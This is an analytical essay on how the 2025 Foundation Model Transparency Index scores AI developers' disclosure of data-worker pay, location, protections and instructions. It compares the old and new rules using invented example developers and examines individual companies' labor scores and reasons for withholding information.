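Each 2025 transparency report, including Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, contains the scoring notes and a model answer for every indicator.

*New human-generated data sources* requires a developer to list its five largest sources, by volume, of data that people made specifically for the model. A source can be an in-house team or a vendor, and the note gives Scale AI as an example.

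*Instructions for data generation* requires the developer to publish the instructions it gave each of those sources. If a vendor manages the workers, the developer only has to publish what it told the vendor, which may differ from what the workers see.

*Data laborer practices* combines pay, location and protections, which were worth a point each in the first two editions. A developer now has to give the pay in dollars or local currency, name any country with at least 25% of the workers, and describe any labor protections. If it leaves out the pay, it gets no credit for the other two. Under an exception in the note, scorers will also award the point if the developer discloses that it "is not aware of data laborer practices".

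The model answer for this indicator describes an in-house team in the United States that earns $20 an hour, and a vendor whose workers in Kenya earn 15,000 shillings a month and have protections for handling toxic content. This fixes one problem with the old wages question, because the Kenyan figure is what the workers receive, not what the vendor charges. At about 129 shillings to the dollar, they earn roughly $116 a month, or 67 cents an hour for a 40-hour week, which is about half the lowest take-home pay that Perrigo reported at Sama. The figure is only an illustration, but a company that gave the same one would earn the point.

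The new questions also cover only people who make new data, and only at the five largest sources, while the old ones covered every phase of data work. A workforce that is 60% in the United States, 20% in Kenya and 20% in the Philippines would appear as American.

Ranking sources by volume works especially poorly for labor, because the most harmful work may involve relatively little data. The new questions might not have covered Sama's labeling of violent and sexual text for OpenAI at all, since that work was used mainly for a filter and might not have been among the five largest sources.

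### Three invented developers under both sets of rules

Suppose developer A names the one vendor whose staff ranked its model's outputs, says these workers are all in Kenya, and describes their counseling and rest breaks. It publishes nothing about their pay or instructions, or about its other partners.

Developer B reports that a vendor's staff ranked its model's outputs, but does not name the vendor. It says it does not know the workers' pay, location or protections.

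Developer C reports that its own employees cleaned the training data and that it acquired no new human-generated data. It publishes nothing else about the employees or partners.

| Developer | Old rules (of 7) | New rules (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 (57%): use of human labor, employer, location, protections | 1 (33%): source |
| B | 1 (14%): use of human labor | 1 (33%): practices |
| C | 2 (29%): use of human labor, employer | 3 (100%): nothing to report on any question |

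A comes first by a wide margin under the old rules, but under the new ones it ties for last with a company that knows almost nothing about its workers. C gets full marks under the new rules without disclosing what anyone earns. A could make its disclosure on practices three times as useful to readers, but its score wouldn't rise until it also published pay.

### The labor scores

The index team published no average labor score in this edition. Seven companies wrote their own transparency reports, and the team wrote the other six from public sources (Stanford CRFM, 2025). The scores in those reports and the subdomain scores in the paper determine the exact labor totals for ten of the 13 companies and the maximum possible totals for the other three.

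| Developer and model | Who wrote the report | Labor points (of 3) | What the score rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | IBM | 3 | No new human-generated data |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | AI21 Labs | 3 | An in-house team in Israel, with its salaries |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Writer | 2 | Instructions, and being unaware of labor practices |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | Amazon | 0 | Uses of human feedback, but no sources |
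| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Google | 0 | General guidelines on hiring data workers |
| OpenAI, o3 | OpenAI | 0 | "Not disclosed" on all three |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Index team | 0 | Standards for vendors, but no pay |
| Midjourney V7; Mistral Medium 3; xAI, Grok 3 | Index team | 0 each | No points anywhere in data acquisition |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Meta | 0 to 2 | No point for instructions |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3; DeepSeek-R1 | Index team | 0 to 2 each | Two points each in all of data acquisition |

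The first ten companies earned eight of 30 points, or 27%. The average for all 13 is between 21% and 36%, depending on the last three companies' scores.

The 27% figure overstates what the public learned. IBM earned its three points on questions marked not applicable, and Writer earned one of its two for saying it did not know. The other four points, three for AI21 and one for Writer, were for describing data work. AI21 was the only one of the ten developers to disclose what any workers earned.

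Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* lists the annotation team's pay as $60,000 to $150,000 a year, plus benefits. The team rates the model's answers for bias, toxicity and accuracy, and writes better versions of the poor ones. These annotators are salaried technology workers. As in 2023, when BLOOMZ used volunteers, the fullest disclosure came from a developer whose data work looks least like the outsourced labeling that prompted the questions.

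The scorers were also somewhat lenient with AI21. They gave it the practices point even though, as they noted in their reason, it named no specific labor protections. They may have read "any labor protections" to mean protections if there are any. Elsewhere in the report, AI21 mentions that outside organizations help filter its data and test its models. The old questions would have covered the people doing this work, but the new ones do not.

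### Points for having no workers, and for not knowing about them

IBM received full marks on the labor questions for stating, "We did not acquire net new human-generated data." But in answer to an earlier question, IBM listed "Scale" among four companies that license data to it, and reported paying it a license fee. If this is Scale AI, IBM earned full labor marks for having no human-generated data while reporting a license from a company that the index itself gives as an example of a source of such data.

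The two answers are compatible. Under the scoring note, data counts as new only if the developer acquired it specifically to build the model, so a ready-made dataset from a labeling company is licensed data. But people probably made at least some of it, and IBM's report contains nothing about them. The old questions had a similar gap, but it matters more now because a company can get full labor marks by buying finished datasets instead of commissioning them.

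Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, is the clearest example of the "not aware" rule. In Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, the company said its annotators labeled patterns of financial risk, put doctors' notes into plain language, and ranked the model's outputs for helpfulness and accuracy. It said they received "detailed onboarding and iterative feedback". On the next question, Writer said it was not aware of labor practices because third parties employed the workers. The scorers accepted this answer and gave Writer the point.

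Writer may well be telling the truth when it says it doesn't know which countries its annotators are in, because a vendor can pass on feedback without revealing much about its staff. It is still strange for a company to know its annotators well enough to correct their early work but not know where they are, and nearly every developer that uses a vendor could give the same explanation.

The rule comes from a reasonable principle. Some companies cannot report a figure because a supplier has it, as when a cloud provider holds the data on energy use. The team therefore decided to award points to developers that disclose what they lack and name the party that has it. The developer Writer named no vendor and got no point for its sources. The labor note is looser than the principle because it doesn't require a name.

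An admission of ignorance shows the public that a company bought people's work without finding out, or at least without being able to report, how the vendor treats them. A customer or regulator could press the company on that. But the scoring also gives developers a reason not to ask. A developer that has never asked its vendor about pay can earn the point by saying it doesn't know, while one that knows the pay but would rather not publish it doesn't get the point. Requiring developers to name the vendor and provide evidence that they had asked would fix much of this.

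### What companies withheld, and their reasons

Anthropic lost a point on practices despite disclosing more about protections than most companies. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay. Its contracts require vendors of crowd work to meet minimum wellbeing standards and to "consider implementing" further good practices. The scorers acknowledged "significant information" on protections but found nothing on compensation. The $16 minimum that Anthropic reported to AFP would have helped, but the company would also have needed to name countries.

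In 2023 Anthropic earned points for both wages and instructions. This time the scorers knew of instructions in its older research, but gave no point because they could not tell whether the company still used them.

Anthropic described information as proprietary on 27 of the index's indicators, only one of which was about labor. On that one, it said its data came from in-house teams and "a variety of third party data generation vendors", and withheld further details to protect its competitive position. That is a plausible reason to keep vendors' names secret, since rivals compete for the same skilled annotators. On licensed data, Anthropic also argued that disclosing sources "does not necessarily make the development more responsible". That is true of labor too, but outsiders can hardly judge how responsible a company is without some information about its suppliers.

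Google gave security as its reason. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, the company warned that details about training data could help attackers with data poisoning, which means planting material in the data to corrupt the model. It withheld its sources of human-generated data for a similar reason, writing that such details provide "a roadmap for attackers". The concern is somewhat plausible even for labor, because someone who knew the vendor could try to get hired and submit bad labels. It is hard to see how it would apply to wages, and Google didn't claim that it did.

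On pay and protections, Google described guidelines it had developed with the Partnership on AI, including one to pay all workers above the local living wage. The scorers gave no point because Google had not described the practices behind Gemini 2.5. Its answer on instructions likewise cited a guideline telling staff to give workers verified instructions, but did not include the instructions themselves.

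Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* describes how the company uses human preferences and expert red teaming, and mentions that Amazon writes guidelines for annotators. On labor practices, Amazon wrote only that it "does not disclose this information publicly", gave no reason, and received a zero. The 2023 rules could be read as giving credit for such a statement, but the 2025 scorers gave none. A company can therefore get credit for stating that it doesn't know what its workers earn, but not for admitting that it keeps their pay secret.

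OpenAI earned the point for labor protections in both earlier editions but lost it in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes the company's statement that "human trainers and researchers" supplied some of the data for o3, but OpenAI answered all three labor questions with "Not disclosed".

Meta earned a point in 2023 for publishing its instructions for creating data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index lists these instructions among the disclosures Meta dropped for Llama 4, which it released without a technical report. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, the company named public data, licensed data and information from its own products as its sources, and did not mention paid annotators. Over the same year, Meta made what the index calls a "major acquisition" of Scale AI, a large labeling firm, which should make these questions easier for Meta to answer than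 for most companies.

### Fewer reports, and the fall in the average

The results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, reports that 30% of the companies contacted (seven of 23) agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia and Cohere were among those that declined, and Stability AI did not reply. One company told the team that it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said it was too busy. A third thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

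The losses were severe for labor disclosure, since Microsoft had earned full labor marks in 2024 and Stability AI had disclosed what it paid outside workers. The team also excluded non-commercial developers, which ruled out BigCode. Mistral's score fell from seven points out of seven to zero out of three. Nothing suggests that its treatment of data workers changed, but it no longer wrote its own report, and the model assessed was a larger closed one instead of a small open one.

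Whether a company or the index team writes the report clearly affects the company's score. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned any points. But Amazon, Google and OpenAI all answered the labor questions themselves, so who wrote the report can't explain their zeros.

The average total score fell from 58 to 40.69. The team describes this as a decline in transparency but warns that the indicators, companies, models and reporting methods all changed. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell from about 55 to 49, a drop of six points compared with 17 for the overall average.

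Without Meta and Mistral, which together lost 66 points, that smaller fall would have been a rise. The other seven companies gained 11 points between them, mostly thanks to IBM and Writer. Because the team had made many questions stricter, a company with a slightly lower score was not necessarily less open than before.

Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 stopped disclosing how much data it trained on, and OpenAI stopped naming its cloud provider. These cases are better evidence of a decline than the average score, because the companies stopped answering questions that hadn't changed. The closest example for labor is Meta's disclosure of its instructions for data workers, although the wording of that indicator changed.

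### The authors' ties to companies

The paper lists several ties between its team and the companies it scores. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, joined Google in October 2025. The team says that it had finalized all scores by then, that he did no further work on the project, and that Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions. Shayne Longpre interned at Google in 2022 and 2024, and Percy Liang was a postdoctoral researcher there until 2012. Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until 2020. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and its parent institute also have partnerships with Google and IBM, which the team says did not affect the results.

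The labor scores give little reason to suspect favoritism. Google received no labor points. IBM's total score of 95 is the highest in the index's history, and its labor points look generous, but they follow from the published rule on companies with no new human-generated data. Anyone can check this in the reports, which give each disclosure and the reason for its score. It is more useful to ask whether the rule applied to IBM is a good one.

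### Disclosure law and 2026

The team expects the law to bring about some of the disclosure that the index has not. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the EU's AI Office. The relevant rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the paper gives 2 August 2026 as the date when penalties begin. By December 2026, developers therefore had a stronger reason to publish these summaries than they had when the team scored them. The team aligned its new indicators with the template's categories of data, and it predicts higher scores on training data in the 2026 edition and later ones.

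It makes no such prediction for labor, and its account of the required summary includes nothing about workers' pay, location or protections. If developers have to list data that people made for them, the summaries could help answer the question on sources. The other two questions are about how developers instruct and treat those people, which a company can leave out even if it describes its data thoroughly.

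The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to comply with the Act, goes a little further by encouraging them to consider making more of their documentation public. As with the index, companies still decide what to disclose. Bommasani was one of the Code's 13 authors. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all signed it by the time the paper appeared, and all four scored zero on labor. The team thinks the Code came too late to affect the 2025 scores, so these zeros are not evidence that it failed.
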